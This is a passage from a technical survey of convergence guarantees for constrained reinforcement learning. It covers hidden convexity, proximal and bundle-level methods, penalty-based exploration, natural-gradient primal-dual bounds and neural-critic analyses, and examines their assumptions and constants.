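In a convex problem, an algorithm can improve by moving in a straight line towards the optimum. Under hidden convexity, the line is straight in U and usually curved in Θ. For two parameter vectors θ and θ' and a fraction α between 0 and 1, let

θ_α = h⁻¹( (1−α) h(θ) + α h(θ') ).

Concavity of R and convexity of C give

V_r(θ_α) ≥ (1−α) V_r(θ) + α V_r(θ') and V_c(θ_α) ≤ (1−α) V_c(θ) + α V_c(θ').

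The modulus condition bounds the distance travelled. If D is the diameter of U, then

‖θ_α − θ‖ ≤ αD/ω.

In the two-state process, the curved path averages the frequencies of two policies instead of their action probabilities, so it stays within the cost limit if both policies do.

An algorithm cannot follow the curved path if h is unknown, but the path only has to exist for the proof to work. If θ' is an optimum θ⋆, some point within αD/ω of the current parameters removes a fraction α of the remaining loss. Without a cost limit, if the gradient of V_r has Lipschitz constant L, a gradient step of size 1/L does at least as well as this point, up to an error of Lα²D²/ω². The gain is proportional to α and the error to α², so the step makes progress when α is small enough. Repeating the argument bounds the number of updates by about LD²/(ω²ε) times a logarithmic factor. Fatkhullin, He and Hu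 also prove a bound of order ε^-3 for noisy gradients.

The constants in a convergence bound can be large enough to outweigh its rate. Fatkhullin, He and Hu cite a hidden convex function in d variables, studied by Jarre, on which any descent method from a certain starting point needs a number of iterations exponential in d to reduce the value by 75 per cent. Inverting the change of variables that makes this function convex means applying a quadratic function repeatedly, which can magnify small differences exponentially.

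### Proximal steps with a relaxed limit

With a cost limit, a step has to improve the reward without breaking the constraint. The first method of Fatkhullin and colleagues is a proximal-point method, which replaces the nonconvex problem with a series of convex ones that penalise distance from the current parameters. At θ_k it approximately solves

maximise V_r(θ) − (ρ̂/2) ‖θ − θ_k‖² subject to V_c(θ) + (ρ̂/2) ‖θ − θ_k‖² ≤ b + τ.

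The method assumes −V_r and V_c are weakly convex, meaning for some ρ, adding (ρ/2)‖θ‖² makes them convex. Choosing ρ̂ = 2ρ therefore makes the subproblem strongly convex. The small tolerance τ relaxes the limit.

Fast solvers for such subproblems need a strictly feasible point. The original problem may have none, for example if b is the lowest cost that any policy can reach. But suppose θ_k satisfies V_c(θ_k) ≤ b + τ, and consider the point θ_α on the curved path to the optimum. Since the optimum costs at most b, the left side of the subproblem's constraint at θ_α is at most

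b + (1−α)τ + ρ̂α²D²/(2ω²).

The path lowers the cost bound by ατ, while the distance penalty adds only a term in α². For α ≤ min{1, ω²τ/(ρ̂D²)}, the slack is at least ατ/2. Every subproblem therefore has a strictly feasible point, even though neither the algorithm nor its user can compute θ_α. If θ_k exceeds the relaxed limit at the start, the method first minimises V_c alone. It cannot get stuck at an infeasible stationary point, because V_c is itself hidden convex.

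The slack can be very small. With τ = 0.01 and ρ̂D²/ω² = 100, α is 0.0001 and the guaranteed slack is 0.0000005. A small slack allows a large multiplier, of order ε^-2 when τ = ε. For smooth problems, Fatkhullin and colleagues use an accelerated solver whose number of steps is proportional to the square root of the multiplier, so each subproblem takes about ε^-1 steps. The method solves about ε^-1 subproblems, for a total of about ε^-2 steps. If the original problem has a Slater margin ξ, the slack no longer shrinks with ε, and the total falls to about ξ^-1·ε^-1.

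For nonsmooth problems, the inner solver steps to increase the penalised reward when the relaxed constraint holds and to reduce the penalised cost when it doesn't. Each subproblem takes about ε^-2 steps, for a total of about ε^-3.

### Linear subproblems and the optimal value

The second method does not depend on Slater's condition. It adapts bundle-level methods, which use linear approximations to narrow down where an optimum could lie. If the optimal value V_r⋆ is known, the standard version moves to the nearest point at which the linearised reward reaches V_r⋆ and the linearised cost is within the limit. In a convex problem the optimum always meets both conditions, so the method never excludes it.

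Negative curvature can make the linear approximation badly wrong. Suppose we maximise cos(πθ) for θ between −0.95 and 0.95. The maximum value is 1, at θ = 0. At θ = 0.891, the curve is almost flat, so the linear model predicts that θ must move a long way to reach the value 1. The standard method jumps to about −0.95 and then oscillates between the two ends of the interval, which are the worst points.

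Fatkhullin and colleagues instead aim for a fraction α of the remaining improvement, with a tolerance τ. The next iterate is the point θ in Θ closest to θ_t that satisfies

∇V_r(θ_t) · (θ − θ_t) ≥ α (V_r⋆ − V_r(θ_t)) − τ,

∇V_c(θ_t) · (θ − θ_t) ≤ −α (V_c(θ_t) − b) + τ.

If τ is at least ρα²D²/(2ω²), the point θ_α on the curved path satisfies both inequalities. The closest such point is no further away than θ_α, so the step has length at most αD/ω. The linear predictions are accurate to order α² over a step this short. The larger of the reward loss and the violation therefore shrinks by a factor of 1−α per step, apart from a small error, and the method needs about ε^-1 steps. In the cosine example, the modified method moves from 0.891 to −0.24 instead of −0.95.

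V_r⋆ is usually unknown, so a second version searches for it. It starts with an upper bound η on V_r⋆ and a number λ at least as large as the optimal multiplier. Strong duality then ensures that the penalised value V_r(θ) − λ·max(0, V_c(θ) − b) never exceeds V_r⋆. At each step, the method uses the midpoint between η and the current penalised value in place of V_r⋆. If this midpoint never exceeds V_r⋆, the run converges. If it does at some step, the midpoint between η and the run's best penalised value is a new upper bound, at most half as far from V_r⋆ as η was. After a logarithmic number of runs, the method returns the policy with the best penalised value.

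The table gives the number of gradient and function evaluations needed for an error of ε in both reward and constraint, without logarithms or other constants:

| Problem | Method | Evaluations | Condition besides hidden convexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsmooth | Proximal point | ε^-3 | None |
| Smooth | Proximal point | ε^-2 | None |
| Smooth | Proximal point | ξ^-1·ε^-1 | Slater margin ξ |
| Smooth | Bundle-level | ε^-1 | V_r⋆ is known |
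| Smooth | Bundle-level with search | λ·ε^-1 | Strong duality and a bound λ on the multiplier |

The proximal-point and known-value bundle bounds hold for the last iterate, and the search version also returns a single solution. However, the analysis assumes exact gradients and values, which a learning agent must estimate from trajectories, and the tests did not involve policies. The largest test had 100 variables, and its objective and constraint were sums of products of powers, which become convex when the variables are replaced by their logarithms. Three of the four variants reached the optimal value, the bundle-level method with known V_r⋆ in fewer than 100 evaluations. The proximal-point method for nonsmooth problems did not reach it in 1,210.

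### Averaged guarantees for convex CMDPs

*Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Concave CMDP with Variance Reduction* (Ying, Guo and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed a policy-gradient method for convex CMDPs. It bounds the average loss and the positive part of the average violation over all iterations. Fatkhullin and colleagues object that positive and negative violations can cancel in this average, so the iterates need not include a policy that is both nearly optimal and nearly feasible. They add that averaging or sampling the iterates does not generally produce a solution.

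The second objection is too strong if the agent draws one of the stored policies at random for each episode. The agent's overall occupancy measure is then the average of the policies' occupancy measures. Because C is convex, its value at this average is at most the average of its values at the individual measures. The mixture therefore meets the limit to within the stated error, and a similar argument applies to the concave objective. As with a linear cost, the limit holds only across episodes, not for each policy.

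### A penalty method for constrained exploration

Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, seek a guarantee for the final policy from sampled trajectories. Their agent maximises the entropy H(d) of its occupancy measure d subject to a convex constraint C(d) ≤ b. The method replaces the constraint with a quadratic penalty and maximises

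H(d) − β · max(0, C(d) − b)².

In each iteration, the agent runs a batch of trajectories and estimates d by counting visits to each state-action pair. It then differentiates the penalised objective with respect to each entry of d and uses these derivatives as temporary rewards in an ordinary policy-gradient step. The derivative of the entropy is −log d(s, a) − 1, so rarely visited pairs get larger rewards. If the policy violates a limit on expected cost, the penalty also lowers each pair's reward by 2β times the violation times the pair's cost. Using the same batch for the counts and the gradient introduces a bias, which decreases at least as fast as one over the square root of the batch size.

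Wolf and colleagues prove that the final policy's expected entropy is within ε of the optimum and its expected violation is at most ε. Reaching this accuracy takes about ε^-2 updates with ε^-4 trajectories each, or ε^-6 trajectories in total. Ignoring constants, that is 10^12 trajectories at ε = 0.01. The penalty weight β must be of order 1/ε, and its formula contains the optimal multiplier.

The theorem covers softmax policies whose unnormalised log-probabilities, the logits, are smooth functions of θ with bounded first and second derivatives. It also assumes strong duality and three properties of the map from θ to occupancy measures:

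- The map is invertible in a neighbourhood of each θ.
- These local inverses are Lipschitz continuous, with one constant for all θ.
- From each θ, a short straight step towards the optimal occupancy measure stays within the image of the neighbourhood.

In a grid world, Wolf and colleagues compared the penalty method with a tuned version of the primal-dual algorithm of Ying and colleagues, using ten random seeds. Over the last 1,000 epochs, the penalty method's policies met the constraint to within 0.01 in 92 per cent of checkpoints. The primal-dual policies oscillated around the limit and met it to within 0.01 in only 51 per cent. The cancellation that the averaged guarantee permits thus also occurred in practice.

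### Do neural networks satisfy the conditions?

Wolf and colleagues verify the three properties for a tabular softmax that fixes one logit per state at zero, which removes the redundant parameter, and restricts the remaining logits to the range from −R to R. They also require every state to have positive starting probability. The attainable occupancy measures then form a convex set, and each logit equals the logarithm of a ratio of two frequencies.

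Wolf and colleagues' lower bound on the modulus is extremely small, about 1.5 × 10^-8 with ten equally likely starting states, four actions, γ = 0.99 and R = 5. The number of updates grows with the inverse square of the modulus. To approximate every policy, including deterministic ones, they let R grow like log(1/ε) but still state a total of ε^-6 trajectories. By their formula, the bound on the modulus then shrinks like ε², and because the number of trajectories grows with the inverse fourth power of this bound, the total rises to at least order ε^-14. The ε^-6 rate applies when R is fixed and the comparison is with policies in the range R allows.

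A more basic difficulty for neural networks is that local invertibility allows separate copies of a policy, such as those obtained by swapping hidden units, but not continuous families of weights that give the same policy. Any network with more weights than free action probabilities fails this condition, as does a smaller one with a separate output bias for each action, since adding the same number to every bias leaves the policy unchanged. If a network has fewer weights than free probabilities, its occupancy measures form a lower-dimensional surface inside the polytope. The third property then requires this surface to contain a straight segment from every point towards the optimum. Even the tied two-state process violates this, because its frequencies (p, p²) lie on a curve.

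Fatkhullin and colleagues suggest replacing the inverse with a generalised inverse, which returns the smallest parameter vector among those that best match a given u. They give piecewise linear maps as an example and state that their proofs only require the generalised inverse to be Lipschitz. That is not enough when several parameter vectors give the same u. For a softmax over two actions, the logits (5, 5) and (0, 0) give the same policy, and the generalised inverse returns (0, 0). The path used in the proof must start at the current parameters when α = 0, but if these are (5, 5), it starts at (0, 0), about 7 units away. This problem does not arise if every small change in u can be achieved by a proportionally small change from the current θ. This condition allows redundant weights, but it must hold with one constant for every θ, and neither paper verifies it for a neural policy.

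Weak convexity permits kinks that point downwards, as in |θ|, but not upwards, as in −|θ|. Networks that use ReLU, a common activation function, can produce both kinds, so even the theory for nonsmooth problems may not cover them.

Hidden convexity has been verified for the linear-quadratic regulator, an example with continuous actions and no neural network. Fatkhullin and colleagues optimise a linear controller K together with a matrix P that describes the accumulated variation of the state, and an equation linking K and P enforces stability. In the variables P and (K − K⋆)P, where K⋆ is the unknown optimal controller, the objective is convex and this equation is linear. The modulus is positive if P stays away from singular matrices and the second variable is bounded. Slater's condition fails because the constraint is an equation, so methods that do not need this condition are useful here.

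Wolf and colleagues also tested their penalty method on continuous control tasks that their theorem does not cover. In one, the agent had to swing up a pole on a cart and explore widely while keeping the cart within a permitted range. Across five seeds and the last 500 epochs, the penalty method met the constraint to within 0.01 in 94 per cent of checkpoints, compared with 53 per cent for the primal-dual method. It kept the pole up for more than 60 steps in 86 per cent of checkpoints, compared with 42 per cent for the primal-dual method.

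## Natural-gradient primal-dual methods and approximation error

Proofs based on hidden convexity require a well-behaved map from parameters to occupancy measures, which large networks generally lack. Ding and colleagues prove global bounds without such a map. Their natural policy gradient primal-dual method (NPG-PD) approaches the global optimum, on average over training, when the policy is a tabular softmax. For networks and other smooth policies, the bound includes an additional error term that depends on how well the policy class can represent the required improvements.

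### The update as a regression

A small change in one weight may reverse a policy's decisions, while the same change in another has almost no effect. The natural policy gradient corrects for this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix F(θ), so that the length of a step reflects the change in the policy. NPG-PD combines this step with one on the multiplier:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + η_1 F(θ_t)^† ∇L(θ_t, λ_t),

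λ_{t+1} = P_Λ( λ_t + η_2 (V_c(θ_t) − b) ).

Here ∇L is the gradient with respect to θ, and † denotes the pseudoinverse, which exists even when F is singular. P_Λ projects onto the interval Λ = [0, 2/((1−γ)ξ)]. The upper end is twice the bound on the optimal multiplier and depends on the Slater margin ξ, so the user has to know a lower bound on ξ. Each iteration takes one step on θ and one on λ, with no oracle.

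The natural gradient also solves a regression problem. Let A_L = A_r − λ_t A_c be the advantage under the penalised reward. Over the state-action pairs that the current policy visits, the vector w_t = (1−γ) F^† ∇L minimises

E[ (A_L(s, a) − w · ∇log π_θ(a|s))² ].

The regression predicts each action's advantage from the derivatives of the policy's log-probabilities. This is called compatible function approximation, and its error is the minimum of the expression. If the error is zero, some small change in θ can shift each action's log-probability in proportion to its advantage.

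### Multiplicative weights in the tabular case

A tabular softmax always has zero error. Its parameter θ_{s,a} affects only the probabilities in state s, and differentiating the softmax gives

w · ∇log π_θ(a|s) = w_{s,a} − Σ_{a'} π_θ(a'|s) w_{s,a'}.

If w is the table of advantages A_L, the sum on the right vanishes, because advantages average to zero under the policy itself. The regression then fits exactly, and the update adds η_1 A_L(s, a)/(1−γ) to each parameter. In terms of probabilities,

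π_{t+1}(a|s) = π_t(a|s) · exp( η_1 A_L(s, a)/(1−γ) ) / Z_t(s),

where Z_t(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the multiplicative-weights update from online learning, which multiplies the weight of each option by an exponential of its latest payoff.

The ordinary gradient for the same parameter is the advantage multiplied by the state's frequency and the action's probability, so it is close to zero for good actions that the policy rarely takes. Suppose a single decision offers rewards of 1 and 0, and the policy chooses the better action with probability 0.01. With a step size of 1, each natural-gradient step multiplies the odds of the better action by e, so its probability passes one half after five steps. An ordinary gradient step initially raises the odds by only 2 per cent, and the probability takes more than 50 steps to reach one half.

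### A global bound without concavity

The performance difference lemma takes the place of concavity in the proof. For any two policies π and π',

V_r(π) − V_r(π') = 1/(1−γ) · E[ A_r^{π'}(s, a) ],

where the expectation is over the pairs that π visits and A_r^{π'} is the advantage relative to π'. To see why, suppose the agent follows π and we add up the discounted advantages relative to π'. On average, the advantage at step t is r(s_t, a_t) + γV'(s_{t+1}) − V'(s_t), where V' is the value of a state under π'. In the discounted sum, all the V' terms cancel except the one for the starting state, which leaves the difference between the two values.

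The lemma is exact, however far apart the policies are. If π is an optimal policy π⋆ and π' is the current policy θ_t, the visit frequencies on the right are those of π⋆, which stay the same throughout training. Each state is then a separate online learning problem, in which the learner chooses action probabilities and receives a new table of payoffs A_L(s, ·) at every iteration. Multiplicative weights has low regret for any sequence of bounded payoffs, meaning that its total payoff is not much below that of any fixed choice of probabilities. The guarantee therefore holds even though the advantages depend on θ in a complicated way.

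More precisely, let D_t be the Kullback-Leibler divergence from π⋆ to the current policy, averaged over the states that π⋆ visits. The update rule gives

D_t − D_{t+1} = η_1 · gap_t − E[log Z_t(s)],

with gap_t = V_r⋆ − V_r(θ_t) + λ_t (V_c(θ_t) − V_c(π⋆)).

A large gap therefore either brings the policy closer to π⋆ or makes log Z_t large. The total decrease in D_t is at most log|A| from a uniform start. Ding and colleagues show that log Z_t is large only if the update substantially improves the Lagrangian. These improvements would also have a bounded sum if λ stayed fixed, and its changes add a term proportional to η_2:

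(1/T) Σ_t gap_t ≤ log|A|/(η_1 T) + 1/((1−γ)² T) + 2η_2/(1−γ)³.

The multiplier update allows the proof to replace λ_t with any fixed λ in Λ, with an added error of λ²/(2η_2 T) + η_2/(2(1−γ)²). Setting λ = 0 bounds the average loss of reward, and setting λ to the top of Λ bounds that loss plus a penalty for the average violation. Some policy has an occupancy measure equal to the average over all the iterates, so the tangent argument for the perturbation function turns the second bound into a bound on the violation alone. This argument needs a penalty coefficient of at least 2λ⋆, which explains the length of Λ.

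Without a constraint, the dual step size η_2 can be zero, and the error falls as 1/T over T iterations. With a constraint, the multiplier λ is slow to reach a useful value if η_2 is small and fluctuates if η_2 is large, and the best compromise gives a rate of 1/√T.

### The constants in the softmax theorem

For rewards and costs between 0 and 1, exact gradients, η_1 = 2 log|A| and η_2 = 2(1−γ)/√T, Ding and colleagues prove

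(1/T) Σ_t (V_r⋆ − V_r(θ_t)) ≤ 7 / ((1−γ)² √T),

max(0, (1/T) Σ_t (V_c(θ_t) − b)) ≤ (2/ξ + 4ξ) / ((1−γ)² √T).

At γ = 0.9, values are at most 10 and the first bound is 700/√T. It falls to 1, a tenth of the maximum value, only after T = 490,000 updates. At γ = 0.99, it takes 49 million updates to reach a tenth of the maximum. The bound on the violation also depends on the margin ξ. At γ = 0.9 and T = 490,000, it is 0.86 for ξ = 1 and 2.9 for ξ = 0.1.

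These are worst cases, but the prescribed step size also makes λ change slowly in practice. In the example with T = 490,000, η_2 is about 0.0003, so λ changes by at most 0.003 per update. If the optimal multiplier is 10, the largest possible value for ξ = 1, λ needs at least 3,500 updates to reach it.

The bounds do not depend on the number of states or actions, so Ding and colleagues call them dimension-free. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) lists the guarantee of the method's 2020 version as dimension-dependent, but that description does not fit these formulas. Each update still takes more computation as the number of states or actions grows, because it computes an advantage for every state-action pair. For ordinary gradients with one probability per pair, Ding and colleagues prove a much weaker bound. It falls like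 T^(−1/4), contains the factor |S||A|/(1−γ)^6, and requires a first policy that earns at least V_r⋆, which means that the policy is either already optimal or breaks the limit.

Like all the main bounds for the methods in this section, the softmax theorem is an average-iterate guarantee. Each exact update raises V_r − λ_t V_c, but either reward or cost can get worse. The violation bound averages signed violations, so safe policies can offset unsafe ones. This remains true even if tightening the limit by an amount of order ε brings the bound to zero. Bounds on the final policy require changes to the method, such as the regularisation that Lu and colleagues use. A version of their method that takes one policy step per multiplier update needs about 1/ε⁷ gradient evaluations.

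### Estimation error and transfer error

A network usually cannot fit every advantage exactly, and strong duality may fail for its policy class. Ding and colleagues compare the network's policy with π⋆, the best policy in the set of all policies, where strong duality holds. The performance difference lemma applies to any pair of policies, so the regret argument still works with two added terms. The first is a curvature term, needed because log π_θ is no longer linear in θ up to a normalising constant. Smoothness keeps this term small. The second is the error in fitting the advantages by regression, measured on the state-action pairs that π⋆ visits.

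Ding and colleagues split the regression error into two parts. The estimation error ε_est is the amount by which the computed w's squared error exceeds that of the best w on the training distribution. It comes from finite samples and imperfect optimisation, so more data reduces it. The transfer error ε_bias is the squared error of the best w on the pairs that π⋆ visits. It remains even with unlimited data, and only a policy class with better features can reliably remove it. The concept comes from *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*.

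The tied two-state process with reward p² and cost p shows how much larger transfer error can be than training error. In the reward regression at p = 0.01, "go" is worth 1 in state B but only 0.01 in state A, where it gives a 1 per cent chance of earning the reward. An exact fit would need w = 1 in B and w = 0.01 in A, but the two states share one parameter. The agent reaches B in one episode out of 100, so the best fit to its own visits is w ≈ 0.02, with a squared error of about 0.0001. The optimal unrestricted policy for a cost limit of 0.5 reaches B in half of its episodes, and the same fit has a squared error of 0.31 on that policy's visits.

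Better exploration only partly reduces the transfer error. Ding and colleagues start the training trajectories from an exploratory distribution ν_0 over state-action pairs. If ν_0 is uniform in this example, the best w rises to about 0.5 and the transfer error falls to 0.16, about the minimum over all w. Using separate parameters for A and B reduces the error to zero.

For general smooth policies, the expected average loss of reward is at most

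C / ((1−γ)^5 √T) + (1 + 2/ξ)/(1−γ)² · ( √ε_bias + √(κ ε_est/(1−γ)) ).

The bound on the average violation has the same form, but its first term is C'/((1−γ)^4 √T) and its errors are multiplied by (2 + ξ)/(1−γ). The relative condition number κ measures how much a regression error can grow when the distribution changes from ν_0 to that of π⋆'s visits. For log-linear policies, the error terms also contain a factor of √|A|, because the transfer error in that case uses uniformly random actions.

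The printed constant C is 1 + log|A| + 5βW²/ξ, where β is the smoothness constant of log π_θ and W bounds the length of w. But the proof produces a term 4βW²/ξ², so the loss bound is looser than printed when the margin ξ is small, though the rate in T does not change.

Even a small transfer error can loosen the bound considerably. If ε_bias is 0.0001, the typical error in a predicted advantage is 0.01. With ξ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this adds 3 to the permitted loss, when the maximum value is 10. At γ = 0.99 it adds 300, which exceeds the maximum value of 100, so the bound gives no information.

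A low training error is weak evidence of a low transfer error. Ding and colleagues bound the transfer error by the training error multiplied by 1/(1−γ) and by the largest ratio of π⋆'s visit frequencies to those in ν_0. If ν_0 is uniform over 10,000 pairs and π⋆ spends half its time on one of them, that ratio is 5,000. They remark that both errors can be small in practice, but computing the transfer error ε_bias directly would require the visit frequencies of π⋆, which is unknown.

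### Trajectories and Fisher non-degeneracy

The sample-based version estimates advantages with the same random stopping as for V_c, with probability 1−γ at each step. The agent follows its policy from ν_0 until it first stops, at some pair (s, a), then continues to a second stop and adds up the rewards from (s, a) onwards. It then returns to s, draws a new action and again adds up the rewards until a random stop. Subtracting the second total from the first gives an unbiased estimate of the advantage of a. Returning to s is easy in a simulator but often impossible on a physical robot.

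Stochastic gradient descent fits w to K such estimates per update. For policies with bounded ∇log π_θ and a non-degenerate Fisher matrix, √ε_est falls like 1/√K. Reducing the error to ε, plus a multiple of √ε_bias that remains, then takes O(1/ε²) updates with O(1/ε²) trajectories each, or O(1/ε⁴) trajectories in total. Under weaker assumptions, √ε_est falls only like K^(−1/4), which raises the total to O(1/ε⁶). The expected number of environment steps over T updates is 4KT/(1−γ). At ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the O(1/ε⁴) rate gives 40 billion steps, ignoring the constants in K and T.

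Fisher non-degeneracy speeds up the regression because it gives the squared error curvature of at least σ_F in every direction of w. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy is proportional to 1/σ_F. The condition fails for a tabular softmax and for networks with redundant weights, because their Fisher matrix F has a zero eigenvalue.

It can also fail without any redundancy. For a choice between two actions with one adjustable logit, the Fisher information is p(1−p), where p is the probability of one of the actions. It falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.0001 at p = 0.0001, which multiplies the required number of samples by 2,500. No positive σ_F works for every θ, because the Fisher information approaches zero as the policy becomes nearly deterministic.

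As printed, Ding and colleagues' assumption cannot hold with more than one parameter. It requires the same σ_F for every distribution over state-action pairs, but a distribution concentrated on a single pair gives a rank-one matrix. The proof needs the condition only for the distributions that occur during training.

For neural policies, the two main requirements are hard to satisfy together, because a small ε_bias calls for a rich policy class but Fisher non-degeneracy rules out redundant weights. The theorem for exact natural gradients, without sampling, avoids this conflict because it uses the pseudoinverse and does not assume non-degeneracy.

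### Learning from one continuing trajectory

Some systems, such as communication networks, run without resets, and their operators care about long-run averages per step. Bai, Mondal and Aggarwal (2024), in *Learning General Parameterized Policies for Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDPs*, gave the first bounds for general policy classes in this setting. They assume ergodicity, meaning that under every policy the agent keeps returning to every state and its visit frequencies settle to values that don't depend on the starting state.

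Regret is the total difference over T steps between the optimal average reward and the rewards the agent receives. The violation is the total cost above the limit, with safe periods again offsetting unsafe ones. Both are at most of order T^(4/5), up to logarithmic factors, plus a term proportional to T√ε_bias. Per step, the first part falls like T^(−1/5), so it reaches 0.01 after 10^10 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the transfer error ε_bias is 0.0001, it adds another 0.01 per step, however large T is.

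The method of Bai and colleagues uses ordinary gradient steps, but its proof relies on the natural gradient. If θ is a stationary point of the Lagrangian for some λ, then w = 0 is a best fit, so the transfer error is the average of A_L² under the visitation distribution of π⋆. By the performance difference lemma, the Lagrangian at θ is at most √ε_bias below its value at π⋆. Fisher non-degeneracy extends this to approximate stationary points, because a small gradient then implies a small w.

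The two assumptions therefore rule out bad stationary points of the Lagrangian. The poor stationary point p = 0 of the tied process does not contradict this, because its transfer error at λ = 0 is 1/3.

Samples from a continuing trajectory are also dependent. The mixing time τ_mix is the number of steps after which the distribution of the agent's state is close to its long-run frequencies, whatever the starting state, under the slowest-mixing policy in the class. If a robot changes rooms with probability 1 per cent per step, its location stays correlated for dozens of steps, so a thousand observations give far less information than a thousand independent ones would.

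Bai and colleagues handle this by dividing training into long epochs and leaving gaps between the segments they use to estimate advantages. The epoch length is proportional to τ_mix and to the hitting time, which is one over the long-run frequency of the least-visited state. The algorithm requires both as inputs. The hitting time is at least the number of states, which defeats much of the purpose of a general policy class. With T = 10^10, a mixing time of 10 and only ten states, the formula gives an epoch longer than the whole run.

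*Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (Xu, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) removes the hitting time and improves the rate. It uses natural-gradient steps and replaces repeated visits to the same state with a linear critic, which estimates values from fixed features of the state.

Their second tool is multilevel Monte Carlo, which corrects for dependence without requiring a long run for every update. The agent draws a random level j with probability 2^(−j) and runs for 2^j steps. It takes the estimate from the first step and adds 2^j times the difference between the average over all 2^j steps and the average over the first half. If the run would exceed a set maximum, the agent uses only the first step. In expectation, this estimate equals the average over the longest permitted run. With a maximum of 1,024 steps, the mean length is only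 about 10, but the rare long runs have large weights, which adds noise.

The table compares the resulting bounds on average loss and violation, without constants and logarithms:

| | Bai and colleagues | Xu and colleagues, τ_mix known | Xu and colleagues, τ_mix unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy step | Ordinary gradient | Natural gradient | Natural gradient |
| Part that shrinks with T | T^(−1/5) | T^(−1/2) | T^(−1/2+ε) |
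| Part that remains | √ε_bias | √ε_bias + √ε_app | √ε_bias + √ε_app |
| Requirement | Known mixing and hitting times | Known mixing time | T of at least τ_mix^(2/ε) |

Here ε is a positive number the user chooses, and ε_app is the critic's largest mean squared error over all policies in the class. The 1/√T rate matches the lower bound for unconstrained problems, so only the constants, logarithmic factors and remaining error terms could be improved.

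The result for an unknown mixing time requires very long runs if ε is small. For τ_mix = 10 and ε = 0.1, the theorem applies only when T is at least 10^20. With ε = 0.25, it applies from T = 10^8, where the shrinking part is 0.01. If the mixing time is 100 instead, ε = 0.25 requires at least 10^16 steps.

The Slater margin ξ also affects the remaining error, though the table does not show this. Xu and colleagues define ε_bias for the combined advantage A_r − λA_c and require a single bound to hold for every λ up to 2/ξ. With ξ = 0.01, λ can reach 200, so a typical error of 0.01 in predicting cost advantages can become an error of 2 in the combined advantage.

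Xu and colleagues expect both remaining errors to be negligible for rich policies and good critics, but the features their critic starts with limit how good it can be. *Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo for Order-Optimal Neural Actor-Critic in Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) keeps the natural-gradient primal-dual update and learns the critic with a neural network.

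## Proofs for neural-network critics and policies

The natural-gradient bounds either take the critic's accuracy as given or assume a critic that is linear in its parameters. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network as the critic, and the squared error is not convex in the network's weights, so gradient descent could stop at a poor fit. Most convergence proofs for neural critics avoid this problem by assuming a network so wide that training hardly changes any individual weight. In this neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, the network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights.

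### Linearising a wide network

Xu, Liang and Lan (2021), in *CRPO*, use a network with one hidden layer,

f(x; W) = (1/√m) Σ_r b_r max(0, W_r · x),

where x is a feature vector for a state-action pair and the width m is the number of hidden units. The output weights b_r keep their random initial values, and training changes only W. Around the initial weights W⁰, the network has the linear approximation

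f_0(x; W) = f(x; W⁰) + ∇f(x; W⁰) · (W − W⁰).

The entries of ∇f(x; W⁰) act as fixed random features. The approximation is linear in W but can still be a complicated function of x.

After each training step, the algorithm projects W back into a ball of radius R around W⁰. On average, a hidden unit's weights can then move by at most R/√m, which is 0.01 for R = 1 and m = 10,000. Each such move changes the output by about R/m, but m changes in the same direction add up to about R. A wide network can therefore fit new data while its weights stay close to their initial values.

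A ReLU unit is linear in its weights as long as its input W_r · x keeps the same sign. In a network with m units, small weight changes flip the sign only for units whose input was already close to zero, a fraction of order 1/√m. These units cause all of the linearisation error, which is typically of order m^(-1/4). *Global Convergence of Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Neural Critic* (Satheesh, Barman and colleagues, 2026) uses smooth activation functions, which reduce the error to order m^(-1/2). Reducing the error tenfold therefore requires 10,000 times as many ReLU units but only 100 times as many smooth ones.

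The critic has to learn action values. For the cost, the action value Q_c(s, a) is the expected discounted cost of taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Temporal-difference learning compares the network's estimate at x with the observed cost c plus the discounted estimate at the next pair x':

W ← W − β ( f(x; W) − c − γ f(x'; W) ) ∇f(x; W),

with step size β. If we replace f by f_0, the expected update is a linear function of W, and small steps bring the critic closer to the solution on average, much as in linear regression. The real network follows the same path up to the linearisation error. After K steps, the critic's mean squared error is at most of order

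1/((1−γ)² √K) + 1/((1−γ)³ m^(1/4)),

apart from logarithms. The width enters as m^(-1/4) because the squared error is proportional to the linearisation error itself, not to its square. Taking the root gives a typical error of order m^(-1/8) after about √m steps.

### From neural critics to neural policies

Proofs for neural-network critics and policies began with problems that have no cost limit. In 2019, Lingxiao Wang and colleagues analysed policy gradients with wide two-layer networks and proved that the natural-gradient version converges to a global optimum at a sublinear rate. The same year, Boyi Liu and colleagues proved sublinear convergence to a global optimum for neural versions of PPO and TRPO, two popular algorithms that restrict how much each update changes the policy.

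The policy in these proofs is a softmax whose logits are τ·f(s, a; W), where τ is a positive scale factor. If the policy and the critic have the same architecture and initial weights, the critic's weight vector w_t is itself an approximate natural-gradient direction. One update is

τ_{t+1} = τ_t + α, τ_{t+1} W_{t+1} = τ_t W_t + α w_t.

The new policy weights are a weighted average of the old ones and the critic's, so they stay in the ball. Because the network is nearly linear in its weights, summing two sets of weights roughly sums their outputs, and each logit rises by about α times the estimated action value. This is the multiplicative-weights update of the tabular case.

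Because the scale τ grows, the policy can change a lot while W hardly moves. With α = 1/√T and T = 10^6 updates, τ reaches 1,000. A difference of 0.01 between two network outputs then multiplies the odds of one action over the other by e^10, or about 22,000.

### Switching between reward and cost

CRPO, short for constraint-rectified policy optimisation, adds a cost limit without a multiplier. At each iteration, it trains the critics and uses them to estimate V_c(θ_t). The next step depends on a tolerance η:

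- If the estimate is at most b + η, the method records the current policy as a candidate and takes a natural-gradient step to raise the reward.
- If the estimate exceeds b + η, the method takes a step to reduce the cost.

At the end, it returns a randomly chosen candidate. If several costs exceed their limits, it can reduce any one of those costs.

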